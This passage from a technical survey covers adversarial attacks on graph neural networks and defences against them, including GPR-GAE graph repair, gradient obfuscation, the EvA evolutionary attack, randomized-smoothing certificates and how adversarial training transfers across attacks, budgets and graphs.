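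For that purpose, Liu, Chen and colleagues let $\varepsilon$ grow without limit, divide by it and reverse the sign. This removes the original edge weights and gives each existing edge a weight equal to the cosine similarity of its endpoints' features. This is a sensible defence in a citation network, where a false link usually joins papers with few words in common. But after the change of sign, the method no longer solves the min-max problem it was derived from. It is closer to GNNGuard, an earlier defence that weights edges by similarity in every layer.

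They first tested this version against Mettack, a poisoning attack. The figures are test accuracies on Cora and PubMed at three budgets.

| Model | Cora, 25% | Cora, 50% | Cora, 75% | PubMed, 25% | PubMed, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 54.1% | 33.6% | 22.9% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| APPNP | 56.1% | 33.2% | 15.6% | 38.4% | 39.9% |
| EvenNet | 76.3% | 71.1% | 67.1% | 84.0% | 81.3% |
| Similarity-weighted diffusion | 76.0% | 70.3% | 66.1% | 86.7% | 85.3% |

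Similarity weighting clearly protects the model here, although EvenNet did slightly better on Cora without it. The table also qualifies an earlier finding about fixed diffusion. In *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024), APPNP and the related model AirGNN were among the most accurate models under Mettack at a 5% budget. At budgets of 25% or more, APPNP had no consistent advantage over a GCN.

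Mettack doesn't take the defence into account, which can make a large difference. EvenNet held up well against Mettack but poorly against the attacks that Lee and Park designed for it. Liu, Chen and colleagues did test their model against one attack designed for it, with 1,000 edge changes. When the changes were made after training, their model kept 72.0% accuracy on Cora and 72.9% on Citeseer, compared with 67.1% and 63.9% for Soft Median. These figures come from a single run.

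They also kept the original sign for other tasks. On three small heterophilic graphs, setting $\varepsilon$ to 1 instead of 0 raised clean accuracy by 2 to 5 points, presumably because weaker links between neighbours reduce harmful smoothing. On Actor, a graph of 7,600 nodes, the gain was only 0.16 points. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 4 lowered accuracy sharply on all four graphs. When they added random noise to Cora's features, the extra term raised accuracy by about one point, and ordinary diffusion provided most of the protection.

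### Learned filters that clean the graph

The most successful use of learnable diffusion since 2023 places it outside the classifier. Lee and Park argue that adversarial training gives one model two conflicting objectives, because a graph with enough false edges carries little information about the labels, and learning from it can degrade what the model learned from the clean graph. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a separate network, GPR-GAE, to repair the graph before the classifier uses it.

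GPR-GAE computes seven polynomials like GPRGNN's, of increasing length and each with its own learned coefficients. It joins their outputs and the unfiltered features into one vector per node, then uses the vectors of two connected nodes to estimate the probability that the edge between them is genuine. This removes the main limitation of GPRGNN, whose 11 coefficients cannot distinguish one neighbour from another.

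Training needs neither labels nor attacks:

1. Add random edges to the training graph, one and a half times as many as it has.
2. Delete a fifth of the original edges and a fifth of the added ones.
3. Multiply the weights of the remaining edges by random factors, so that the largest can be three times the smallest.
4. Train the network to give original edges a high probability and added edges a low one.

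At test time, GPR-GAE replaces the edge weights with its estimated probabilities, runs again on the reweighted graph, and repeats this up to five times. The classifier receives the final weights without rounding, so an attacker can compute gradients through the whole process.

The next table compares this method on Cora with Lee and Park's most robust adversarially trained model, a GPRGNN trained against PR-BCD.

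| Model | Clean | LR-BCD, 25% | PR-BCD, 25% | PR-BCD, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained GPRGNN | 79.5% | 68.5% | 61.1% | 48.5% |
| Ordinary GCN with GPR-GAE | 79.4% | 74.1% | 69.7% | 61.3% |
| Ordinary GPRGNN with GPR-GAE | 81.6% | 76.4% | 70.6% | 64.2% |

Even a GCN, which gains almost nothing from adversarial training, beat the adversarially trained GPRGNN after GPR-GAE cleaned its input. Lee and Park found the same advantage over adversarial training on Citeseer, Cora-ML, PubMed and the heterophilic graph Chameleon. Random edges may be good enough for training because, like an attacker's edges, they usually join nodes that have little in common.

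The attacks in these tests had full access to GPR-GAE and the classifier, but to find damaging edges they had to follow a gradient back through up to five rounds of repair, each with its own nonlinear functions. If that gradient is a poor guide, the attacks will miss harmful edges and the accuracies in the table will be too high. To check that repeated repair stabilizes, Lee and Park added random edges to the test graph and measured how much the output changed. This test cannot show whether a better search would find a graph that GPR-GAE fails to repair.

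## Misleading gradients and the measurement of robustness

High accuracy after an attack can mean that the model withstands harmful edges, or only that the attack failed to find them. This doubt already applied to GPR-GAE, because an attacker has to backpropagate through several rounds of repair. When a model appears robust because its gradients mislead the attack, the effect is called gradient obfuscation.

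In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from a leading machine-learning conference, all of which were claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

Athalye and colleagues identified three causes of misleading gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because a step in the model is numerically unstable or has no usable derivative. Stochastic gradients come from models that make random choices at test time, so a single gradient is a poor guide to the model's average behaviour. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in long chains of computation, for example when a defence feeds its output back in as input several times. GPR-GAE does this, but that alone doesn't prove its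 gradients are useless.

An attacker can work around each cause of misleading gradients. If the defended model contains a step that has no useful gradient, the attacker can run the model unchanged but replace that step with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. The attacker can handle randomness by averaging the gradient over many runs, and can sometimes avoid a long loop by rewriting the problem in other variables.

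### Where graph models mislead an attack

Many graph defences contain a hard edge filter. Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes whose features have too little in common, and GNNGuard does something similar in every layer. The gradient for a filtered edge is zero. In Jaccard-GCN this zero is correct, since the features don't change and the filter will remove the edge whatever else the attacker does. GNNGuard's second layer compares hidden representations, which depend on the other edges, so an edge that the filter blocks now may pass after the attacker changes another edge.

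The averaging layer from the earlier examples shows how a zero gradient can hide an attack. Suppose a node has evidence 0.2 and two neighbours at 0.5, so its average is 0.4, and a filter ignores any new neighbour more than 1.5 away from the current average. A node at −1.4 is 1.8 away, so adding an edge to it has no effect, and the gradient for that edge is zero. If the attacker first adds a neighbour at −1.0, which passes the filter, the average falls to 0.05. The node at −1.4 is now only 1.45 away, and adding it lowers the average to −0.24, which changes the prediction. PR-BCD could miss this pair of edge flips because it replaces candidates whose weights stay at zero.

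Matrix decompositions can make gradients unstable for a different reason. SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with an approximation built from its leading singular vectors. The derivative of such a vector contains terms divided by the difference between two singular values. If the values are 5.00 and 4.99, dividing by 0.01 makes the term a hundred times larger, so a tiny change to the graph can change the gradient sharply.

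A loss can also saturate. The tanh margin is nearly flat for confident predictions. Multiplying a model's scores by ten changes no prediction, but it can change a node's margin from −0.5 to −5. The gradient of the loss with respect to the original margin then falls from 0.79 to 0.0018. At a scaled margin of −10, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient to exactly zero. The node is as easy to misclassify as before, but its loss no longer gives the attack a gradient to follow.

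Numerical faults can also make gradients misleading. GNNGuard divides each node's similarity scores by their sum, unless the sum is below $10^{-6}$. The derivative of $1/s$ is $-1/s^2$, so a sum of $10^{-5}$ can scale the gradient by a factor of ten billion. Mujkanovic and colleagues raised the threshold to $10^{-2}$ while they searched for harmful edges. They recommend such changes only for the search, and test the resulting graph on the unmodified defence.

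### Warning signs and their limits

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of misleading gradients:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients does more damage than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still leaves some predictions correct.
- Random sampling finds damaging inputs where a gradient attack finds none.
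- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

On graphs, these signs don't always mean that a defense has made the gradients misleading. An MLP ignores edges, so its accuracy stays the same however many edges an attacker changes. It shows the third and fifth signs although its gradients are not misleading. Local budgets can also make accuracy level off, because the attacker runs out of permitted changes at the vulnerable nodes. A search without gradients can beat a gradient attack even on an undefended GCN. A sign is therefore informative mainly when it is stronger in the defended model than in an undefended one.

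A model that shows none of the signs may still have misleading gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied an image defence that had passed all five checks. The defence adds learned random noise to a network. In one test, the noise raised accuracy under a standard gradient attack from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged 25 noisy gradients at each step, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise. Both networks had been adversarially trained, so adversarial training doesn't prevent another component from obfuscating the gradients.

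### Can training reward a misleading gradient?

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the graph that the inner search finds. That loss can fall because the model withstands harmful edges or because it steers the search towards harmless ones, and the loss alone is not enough to tell which has happened. Suppose one version of a model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, which a short attack finds. Another has a worst-case loss of 1.0, but the same attack only reaches 0.4. Training with this attack will lead towards the second version because its measured loss is lower, although it is more vulnerable.

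A weaker search makes this more likely because it misses more harmful graphs. In the scaling example, a model could weaken the attack by enlarging its scores. Gosch and colleagues discourage this during training with a penalty on large weights. They also use the tanh margin as the training loss, so the model gains little from enlarging its scores once a prediction is confident.

Athalye and colleagues cite earlier research in which image networks learned to produce gradients that point in the wrong direction. But they concluded that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not obfuscate gradients. Gradient attacks still succeeded against that network on about half the images, and its developers had already run all the checks on the list. Mądry and colleagues used a seven-step attack during training, so a short inner search does not necessarily produce misleading gradients.

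The GPRGNN of Gosch and colleagues remained much more robust than a GCN under test attacks far longer than those used in training, so it had not merely learned to withstand short attacks. But the longer attacks follow the same kind of gradient, so misleading gradients could make them fail too. An attack that doesn't use gradients is a better test, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues have run one on adversarially trained graph models.

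### What adaptive attacks revealed

An adaptive attack targets the defended model, including its defence. Until 2022, most papers on graph defences took the easier approach of computing harmful edges on an ordinary GCN and applying them to the defended model. This shows whether a defence blocks edges chosen to mislead another model.

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by approach and chose seven, usually the most cited in each group, before running any experiments. Some repair the graph, some change how the model trains, and others change how it combines information from neighbouring nodes. To avoid dismissing a defence because of poor settings, they tuned each one for robustness while keeping its clean accuracy the same. They also tuned the undefended GCN.

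For attacks on the whole test set, they summarised robustness over all budgets by the area between the model's accuracy and that of an MLP:

$$\mathrm{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0} \left(c(b) - a_{\mathrm{MLP}}\right)\,db$$

Here $c(b)$ is the accuracy after the strongest attack with budget $b$, and $b_0$ is the budget at which this accuracy falls to the MLP's, $a_{\mathrm{MLP}}$. Beyond that budget, a defender would do better to discard the edges. They rescaled the area so that an MLP scores 0% and a model that is always right scores 100%. For attacks on single nodes, they used the ordinary area under the curve.

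Adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40% on average, which can correspond to a much smaller drop in accuracy. Suppose a model's accuracy starts at 80% and falls linearly as the attack budget grows, while an MLP scores 60%. If a stronger attack reduces the model's accuracy to the MLP's at a budget of 3% instead of 5%, the area used as the score shrinks by 40%. At a budget of 2%, the stronger attack leaves accuracy only about five points lower, at 66.7% instead of 72%.

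Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN under attacks on the whole test set, and most of the rest did about as well as it. GRAND and Soft Median kept some advantage in some settings, though less than their developers had reported. The comparison covers two small citation networks, and the defences that held up differed between them.

#### The case of SVD-GCN

SVD-GCN appeared robust because its low-rank approximation mostly removed the edge changes made by earlier attacks. An attacker who knows about the approximation can choose changes that remain after it, but the unstable gradient of the singular value decomposition makes this difficult.

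Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the decomposition during the search with a smooth estimate of how much of each new edge would survive. Edges to well-connected nodes were especially effective. On Cora-ML, the resulting attack reduced accuracy to below 24% with a budget of 2% of the edges. The first working version of this attack took about three days to develop, whereas the one against Jaccard-GCN took half an hour.

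SVD-GCN's developers had already tested it with an adaptive attack. That attack did less damage than the later one, even though it could use fractional edges and the later one could not, which shows that an adaptive test can still be too weak.

The perturbed graphs from the study are now used as a quick screening test. A defence that fails on any of them is not robust, but one that passes may still be vulnerable. SVD-GCN, for example, is vulnerable even though it partly withstands the graphs computed for the other models.

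#### Why adversarial training was left out

The study did not test adversarial training, so the 40% figure does not apply to it. In an appendix, Mujkanovic and colleagues give three reasons for leaving it out. In a poisoning attack, the defender has only the corrupted graph, and adversarial training around that graph might reinforce the damage. An adaptive poisoning attack would also have to compute gradients through a whole training run that itself contains many attacks, which takes a great deal of computation. Finally, they considered adversarial training against edge changes an unsolved problem that needed its own paper, and they attributed its gains so far to other techniques, such as self-training.

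The first two reasons concern only poisoning. In evasion, the attacker targets a trained model with fixed parameters, so an adaptive attack is no harder to compute than on any other GPRGNN or GCN. Gosch and colleagues filled this gap a year later by attacking each adversarially trained model directly with PR-BCD and LR-BCD, although both are gradient attacks.

### An evolutionary search for harmful edges

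EvA, the attack by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, needs no gradients. It treats the model as a black box and searches for a set of edge flips that lowers accuracy as far as possible. In the standard configuration it works like this:

1. Create 1,024 random candidates. Each is a list of edge flips that uses up the budget, and every flip has at least one end at a node under attack.
2. Run the model on the graph that each candidate produces, and record the accuracy on the attacked nodes.
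3. Choose parents for the next generation. For each parent, draw two candidates at random and keep the more damaging one.
4. Cut both parents' lists at 30 random places and build a new candidate from alternating pieces.
5. Replace each flip in the new candidate with probability 1%. New flips must touch a node that the model still classifies correctly.
6. Keep the best old candidates, add the new ones and return to step 2, for 500 rounds in total.

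Suppose one candidate contains two edge flips that together make the model misclassify node 1, and another contains two that do the same for node 2. Combining their lists can produce a candidate that makes the model misclassify both nodes. The search evaluates graphs in which each edge is either present or absent, so there is no relaxation gap. It also measures the combined effect of the flips instead of adding up their separate effects.

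Each candidate takes up only as much memory as its list of flips. Several candidates can also form one large graph of disconnected parts, which the model processes in a single run. But a population of 1,024 and 500 rounds require evaluating about 512,000 graphs, while PR-BCD needed 600 gradient steps in the same experiments.

On average, EvA lowered accuracy by about 11 points more than the best earlier attack. The table compares it with PR-BCD on an undefended GCN, with a 10% attack budget and test nodes that were absent during training.

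| Graph | Accuracy after PR-BCD | Accuracy after EvA |
|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 58.5% | 42.0% |
| Citeseer | 74.3% | 58.3% |
| PubMed | 55.5% | 42.9% |

The difference was even larger for some models. With a 15% budget on Cora-ML, a graph attention network kept 39.9% accuracy after PR-BCD but only 9.4% after EvA.

Much of EvA's strength comes from using accuracy as the objective. On Cora-ML with a 10% budget, EvA reduced the GCN's accuracy to 42.0% with this objective, but only to 68.8% with cross-entropy. A gradient attack cannot use accuracy directly. But EvA worked nearly as well with the tanh margin, which PR-BCD uses, so the objective doesn't explain the whole difference between the two attacks. Akhondzadeh and colleagues suspect that PR-BCD gets stuck in local optima.

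Their scaling experiments support this. They increased PR-BCD's block size from 500 pairs to 4 million and gave it more steps, but the attack hardly improved. EvA kept finding more damaging graphs as its population grew. A common way to check a gradient attack is to add steps until accuracy stops falling. PR-BCD had converged by that check, yet much more damaging graphs existed within the same budget.

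#### Where gradients still do better

The gradient attack PR-BCD still beat EvA when the attacker could make only one change to mislead a single node, but EvA did better with two or more. With up to ten changes per node on Cora-ML, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two. For single nodes, EvA has to use the tanh margin, because accuracy on one node is either 0 or 1 and doesn't show whether a candidate is getting closer to success.

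Local budgets are a more important exception. Akhondzadeh and colleagues describe their attack as consistently better than LR-BCD. It was better on Cora-ML, but on PubMed with a 15% budget, a GCN kept 61.0% accuracy after the local version of EvA and only 56.8% after LR-BCD. The local version has to remove flips whenever a node exceeds its limit, which may break up useful combinations.

Large graphs are difficult too. On OGB arXiv with a 1% budget, EvA left the GCN with 66.9% accuracy, slightly above the 66.3% under PR-BCD. Dividing the attacked nodes into groups and attacking each group in turn lowered accuracy to 61.1%. This division also made PR-BCD considerably stronger, so it is worth using with either attack.

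### EvA against adversarially trained models

If adversarial training mainly taught models to mislead PR-BCD, their advantage should shrink under EvA. Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained models on Cora-ML with a 20% budget and attacked them with several methods. The table shows accuracy at a 10% attack budget. The last column gives the difference in accuracy between PR-BCD and EvA in percentage points.

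| Model | Trained against | LR-BCD | PR-BCD | EvA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | No attack | 64.4% | 58.5% | 42.0% | 16.5 |
| GCN | PR-BCD | 69.4% | 64.1% | 49.1% | 15.0 |
| GPRGNN | No attack | 62.6% | 57.9% | 42.2% | 15.7 |
| GPRGNN | LR-BCD | 71.3% | 66.9% | 56.6% | 10.3 |

The advantage of adversarial training was larger under EvA than under PR-BCD, at 14.4 points versus 9.0 for GPRGNN and 7.1 versus 5.6 for the GCN. The gap between the two attacks' results was also no larger for the adversarially trained models than for the ordinary ones. This is good evidence that the gain reflects real resistance to harmful edges. However, it comes from one graph, and the ordinary GPRGNN's accuracy under EvA varied by 8.5 points across splits.

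The trained GPRGNN appears to keep 66.9% accuracy when tested only with PR-BCD, but EvA lowers this to 56.6%. The figures Gosch and colleagues reported for their GPRGNN probably overstate its worst-case accuracy in a similar way, even if its lead over a GCN is real.

Training against EvA, the stronger attack, added little robustness. At a 5% budget, a GCN trained against EvA kept 57.9% accuracy under EvA, compared with 56.3% after training against LR-BCD. GPRGNN's accuracy under EvA was lower after training against EvA (60.9%) than after training against PR-BCD (62.9%) or LR-BCD (63.4%). These differences are within the variation between splits, so they don't establish a ranking of the training attacks.

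The amount of computation the search needs may be part of the explanation. Half a million evaluations are feasible for one test but not in every epoch of training, and a shortened evolutionary search loses much of its advantage over a gradient attack. The remaining weakness may also lie in the architecture, since GPRGNN can't reject individual edges however good its training examples are.

### Certificates as the opposite bound

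Accuracy after an attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. A certificate proves that no change to the input up to a given size can alter a node's prediction. Certified accuracy, the share of test nodes that are both correctly classified and certified, is therefore a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and misleading gradients cannot distort it.

Gosch and colleagues used sparse randomised smoothing, a method that works with any classifier. It creates many random versions of the graph, runs the model on each and takes a vote. Every existing edge disappears with probability $p_- = 0.6$, and every unconnected pair gains an edge with probability $p_+ = 0.01$. If $\phi(A)$ is the random graph and $f$ the model, the vote share for class $y$ is

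$$g_y(A) = \Pr\left[f(\phi(A)) = y\right]$$

Changing a few edges of $A$ changes the probabilities of the random graphs only slightly, so the vote can't shift by much. Suppose the correct class has vote share $p$ and an attacker adds one edge. In the original graph, this pair has no edge in 99% of the random versions. After the attack, it has none in 60%. In the worst case, the model votes correctly only when the edge is absent, and the new vote share is

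$$p\cdot\frac{0.6}{0.99}$$

This is above one half whenever $p$ is greater than 0.825. A prediction with at least 82.5% of the votes therefore survives any single added edge, wherever the attacker puts it. The same reasoning gives the following thresholds for other changes:

| Changes to the graph | Vote share needed for a guarantee |
|---|---|
| 1 deletion | 69.7% |
| 5 deletions | 95.9% |
| 1 addition | 82.5% |
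| 3 additions | 99.0% |

The true vote share is unknown, so Gosch and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 random graphs and allowed for sampling error at a significance level of 5%. The next table shows their results for Citeseer. The second column is the ordinary model's clean accuracy, and the other three are for the smoothed model.

| Model | Without smoothing | Smoothed, no attack | 3 additions | 5 deletions |
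|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.0% | 38.3% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| GCN trained against LR-BCD | 71.8% | 35.3% | 12.4% | 17.9% |
| GPRGNN | 74.2% | 56.2% | 44.1% | 46.1% |
| Soft Median | 72.9% | 63.5% | 62.0% | 62.3% |
| GPRGNN trained against LR-BCD | 73.7% | 72.3% | 69.1% | 69.8% |
| GPRGNN trained against PR-BCD | 72.6% | 71.2% | 70.7% | 70.7% |

Adversarially trained GPRGNN far outperforms the GCN. But the smoothed GCN classifies only 38.3% of the nodes correctly before any attack, so most of its failure comes from the smoothing.

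#### How much noise the smoothing adds

Smoothing adds an edge between each unconnected pair of nodes with a probability of 1%. The version of Citeseer in these experiments has 2,110 nodes and 3,668 edges, according to Mujkanovic and colleagues, so 2,221,327 pairs are unconnected. Smoothing therefore adds about 22,200 random edges, and it keeps about 1,470 of the genuine ones. Around 94% of the edges in each random graph are false, and the average node has 21 false neighbours and 1.4 genuine ones.

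A GCN trained on the clean graph is unlikely to classify such a noisy input correctly. A model that relies mostly on a node's own features does much better, and an MLP's certified accuracy would equal its clean accuracy for any number of edge changes because it ignores edges. High certified accuracy with this much noise may therefore mean that a model makes little use of edges, so the table should include an MLP for comparison. GPRGNN trained against PR-BCD learned to suppress much of the information from neighbours. It has the highest certified accuracy and loses only half a point between no changes and three additions.

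Less noise would keep more of the graph but weaken the guarantee. With $p_+ = 0.001$, smoothing would add about 2,200 edges. The vote share needed to withstand three additions would then rise from 99.0% to 99.9%.

The certificates apply to the smoothed model, which must run thousands of times for each prediction, whereas PR-BCD and LR-BCD attacked the ordinary model. The certificates also cover only three additions or five deletions, while a 25% attack budget on the Citeseer test nodes allows about 90 changes. The two kinds of test therefore do not give lower and upper bounds on the same quantity, and worst-case accuracy at the 25% budget could be well below the figures from both.

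An attacker can also target the certificate. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used EvA to reduce the number of nodes with a guarantee in an adversarially trained, smoothed GPRGNN. With a 5% budget on Cora-ML, certified accuracy fell below that of an MLP, while ordinary accuracy stayed the same. A defender who checked the model only on labelled nodes would not notice the attack. This doesn't refute the certificate, because the attacker changed far more edges than it covers, but a guarantee around an already altered graph gives little information about the original one.

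### Testing a defence

A convincing test of an adversarially trained graph model combines several of these methods:

1. Test on new nodes, so that the model can't profit from having memorised the clean graph, and state how the budget counts edges.
2. Train an undefended GCN, an MLP and the same architecture without adversarial training. Tune them as carefully as the defence, and give them self-training if the defence uses it.
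3. Apply random changes and published perturbed graphs. A defence that fails here needs no further testing.
4. Attack the finished model with PR-BCD and LR-BCD, using the tanh margin and many more steps than in training. During the search, replace hard filters and unstable steps with smooth versions, and average the gradients of random models.
5. Pick a sample of edges, flip each one and compare the actual change in loss with the change that the gradient predicts. Do this for the undefended model too. If the gradient is much less accurate for the defended model, repair the attack before trusting its result.
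6. Run EvA as well, because it does not depend on the gradient. For single nodes with small budgets, trying every flip is also feasible.
7. For each budget, report the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved. Include attacks with smaller budgets or tighter local limits, since the attacker could have used those too.
8. If the paper reports certificates, state the amount of noise and the certified accuracy of an MLP.

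The fifth step can also run during training. Every hundred epochs or so, a long attack or a short evolutionary search on the current model would show how much damage the usual 20-step attack misses. If the missed damage grows as training goes on, training is making the model's gradients misleading.

Some recent papers still fall well short of such a test. In *GJDNet*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a model that excludes neighbours with unusual similarity scores. Hard filters of this kind can hide harmful edges from a gradient. They test the model against Min-Max (a general attack on the whole graph), Nettack and random edge changes, none of which is designed to get around the filter.

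The results that Cui and colleagues report for an undefended GCN suggest that their main attack, Min-Max, was weak. On Cora, changing 5% of the edges with Min-Max lowered the GCN's accuracy only from 83.3% to 82.5%. The attack that Xu and colleagues used in 2019 lowered a GCN's accuracy by almost ten points with the same nominal budget. With 25% of the edges changed, the GCN tested by Cui and colleagues lost 9.4 points and GJDNet lost 7.9, so most of GJDNet's lead under attack already existed on the clean graph.

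Other tests from 2026 range from the random edge changes used on AdvSynGNN to the fully informed money launderer simulated by Heijmans and colleagues. Only a test with an informed attacker can show whether a defence fails once the attacker knows about it.

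## Transfer to other attacks, budgets and graphs

A defender has to choose a training attack before knowing what a real attacker will do. The attacker may use a different method to choose which edges to change, change more of them than the defender expected, or add fake accounts instead of changing the existing graph. Adversarial training is only useful in practice if some of its protection carries over to such cases.

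### Swapping the training and test attacks

LR-BCD is PR-BCD with added limits, so a model that withstood everything PR-BCD could do would also withstand LR-BCD with the same global budget. The reverse is not true. However, training against LR-BCD should in theory produce the best model against an LR-BCD attacker, because it doesn't prepare the model for changes that attacker can't make.

Gosch and colleagues tested both combinations after training with a 20% budget. The table shows GPRGNN's accuracy on new nodes under attacks with a 25% budget. All three versions used self-training.

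| Graph | Test attack | Self-training only | Trained against LR-BCD | Trained against PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | LR-BCD | 63.7% | 70.1% | 68.5% |
| Citeseer | PR-BCD | 57.6% | 60.9% | 64.3% |
| Cora | LR-BCD | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Cora | PR-BCD | 60.8% | 60.9% | 66.3% |
| Cora-ML | LR-BCD | 65.5% | 74.4% | 76.7% |
| Cora-ML | PR-BCD | 54.9% | 60.8% | 69.0% |
| PubMed | LR-BCD | 61.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
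| PubMed | PR-BCD | 50.8% | 59.9% | 68.8% |

On three of the four graphs, training against PR-BCD gave better protection than training against LR-BCD under both attacks. Gosch and colleagues conclude from the fourth, Citeseer, that each training attack protects best against itself. But LR-BCD training was ahead under LR-BCD there by 1.6 points, or about three test papers per split, which is well within the variation between splits.

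Training against PR-BCD transferred well to LR-BCD attacks, under which it added between 4.5 and 14.5 points to self-training. Training against LR-BCD transferred less reliably to PR-BCD attacks. On PubMed, it added 12.9 points under LR-BCD and 9.1 under PR-BCD, but on Cora it added 2.4 points under LR-BCD and only 0.1 under PR-BCD.

The choice also depends on how often attacks happen, because PR-BCD training gives lower clean accuracy than LR-BCD training. On Cora, clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower, but accuracy under PR-BCD attack was 5.4 points higher. If every attack is a PR-BCD attack with a 25% budget, PR-BCD training gives the higher average accuracy only when the graph is under attack more than about 32% of the time. For LR-BCD attacks, the threshold is 54%. On PubMed, clean accuracy was only 0.1 points lower, so PR-BCD training gives the higher average accuracy even if attacks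 are rare.

These results don't extend to every architecture. On Cora-ML and PubMed, the graph attention network was more accurate under both attacks after LR-BCD training than after PR-BCD training. On Cora-ML, its accuracy under PR-BCD was 54.9% after LR-BCD training, compared with 51.0% after PR-BCD training. Training with a larger perturbation set therefore doesn't always make a model more robust, perhaps because some models have trouble learning from such heavily damaged graphs.

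Gosch and colleagues also trained GPRGNN against PR-BCD on Citeseer and tested it against two other attacks. Under a projected gradient attack on all node pairs with a 25% budget, it kept 64.8% accuracy, compared with 57.6% for an ordinary GPRGNN. Under the rule-based DICE attack, the figures were 73.1% and 70.9%. Neither is a demanding test of transfer, because the first attack is closely related to PR-BCD and DICE is weak. The gains on Cora-ML are better evidence, because they carried over to EvA, which doesn't use gradients.

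### Smaller and larger budgets

Training with a 20% budget helped less against small attacks than against large ones. The next table shows how many points adversarial training added to self-training for GPRGNN under the attack used in its training.

| Graph | LR-BCD, 5% | LR-BCD, 10% | LR-BCD, 25% | PR-BCD, 5% | PR-BCD, 10% | PR-BCD, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 0.8 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
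| Cora | 0.0 | −0.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Cora-ML | 1.3 | 4.1 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 14.1 |
| PubMed | 6.6 | 8.8 | 12.9 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 18.0 |

On Cora, adversarial training would give no benefit over self-training alone against LR-BCD attacks with budgets of up to 10%. Small attacks leave less accuracy to recover, but that is only part of the reason, since self-training alone still lost 10 points at the 10% budget.

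The protection did not collapse at a 25% attack budget, slightly above the 20% used in training. By contrast, the GCN of Xu and colleagues lost most of its gain when the attack budget was twice the training budget. The two results are hard to compare because Xu and colleagues tested a much larger budget increase, in a transductive setting and with a less flexible architecture.

Lee and Park tested a larger increase in attack budget on Cora. Their GPRGNN, trained against PR-BCD at a 20% budget, lost 18.4 points between the clean graph and a 25% attack, and another 12.6 points between 25% and 50%. Its performance kept declining beyond the training budget but did not suddenly collapse.

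### A graph with 169,343 papers

The results on OGB arXiv are much weaker. Gosch and colleagues trained with a 5% budget. They did not use self-training because every node in the training graph already had a label. The table gives GPRGNN's accuracy.

| Test attack | Ordinary training | Trained against LR-BCD | Trained against PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| LR-BCD, 1% | 63.9% | 64.4% | 63.8% |
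| LR-BCD, 2% | 60.7% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| LR-BCD, 5% | 54.6% | 55.9% | 55.5% |
| LR-BCD, 10% | 52.3% | 53.5% | 52.7% |
| PR-BCD, 2% | 61.0% | 59.8% | 59.6% |
| PR-BCD, 5% | 54.0% | 53.4% | 52.0% |
| PR-BCD, 10% | 50.3% | 48.4% | 44.4% |

Training against LR-BCD raised accuracy under LR-BCD by at most 1.3 points and lowered it under PR-BCD. Training against PR-BCD made the model less accurate under PR-BCD than the ordinarily trained model at every budget in the table, including the 5% budget used in training. Up to that budget, it trailed the ordinary model by about as much as it did in clean accuracy. At 10%, the model trained against PR-BCD fell 25.9 points from its clean accuracy and the ordinary model fell 21.6, so training had made the model more vulnerable.

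Gosch and colleagues still describe adversarial training as generally effective on this graph. In a separate experiment, they trained GPRGNN against LR-BCD with a 10% budget and found that the attacker needed twice as many changes to push its accuracy below that of an MLP. This may correspond to only a small difference in accuracy, because the ordinary model's accuracy under LR-BCD fell by only 2.3 points between budgets of 5% and 10%. At that rate, one extra point of accuracy raises the budget needed to push the model below the MLP by about two percentage points.

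They think the results differ because OGB arXiv has a different structure from the smaller graphs, so that even a 1% or 2% budget allows many changes and does a lot of damage. The number of changes is large in total but small per node. The average paper has about 14 edges, so if the test papers are typical, a 1% budget allows about one changed edge for every 14 test papers. The graph does seem fragile, though, because LR-BCD with this budget still lowered the ordinary GPRGNN's accuracy by eight points, which is more than one misclassified paper per changed edge.

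But fragility alone does not explain why training failed. On the same graph, training against LR-BCD raised APPNP's accuracy from 48.4% to 54.0% under LR-BCD with a 10% budget, and from 46.9% to 50.4% under PR-BCD. On the small citation networks, APPNP had gained less from adversarial training than GPRGNN.

A weak attack search during training may partly explain this result. On OGB arXiv, a 20-step attack can examine at most 0.4% of the possible pairs, even with the large blocks used in the final test. On Cora, 20 blocks of 500,000 pairs add up to more than all the pairs in the graph. Training on OGB arXiv may therefore prepare the model for moderately harmful edges, while the 400-round test attack finds worse ones. Repeating the training with longer attacks would test this. If the results didn't improve, the missing self-training or the way GPRGNN learns its coefficients would be more likely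 causes.

### Injected nodes

In many applications, an attacker can create new nodes more easily than edit existing ones. A spammer, for example, can open accounts but can't log in to other people's. In *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) tested attacks that add a limited number of nodes, each with a limited number of edges and with features inside a fixed range. The attacker doesn't know the defended model and computes the attack on another one, so these are transfer attacks.

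The next table shows results on a graph of 659,574 nodes under TDGIA, the strongest of five injection attacks. The last two columns cover only test nodes with few edges. R-GCN is a GCN variant designed for robustness, and TAGCN learns separate weights for each distance in the graph, as GPRGNN does.

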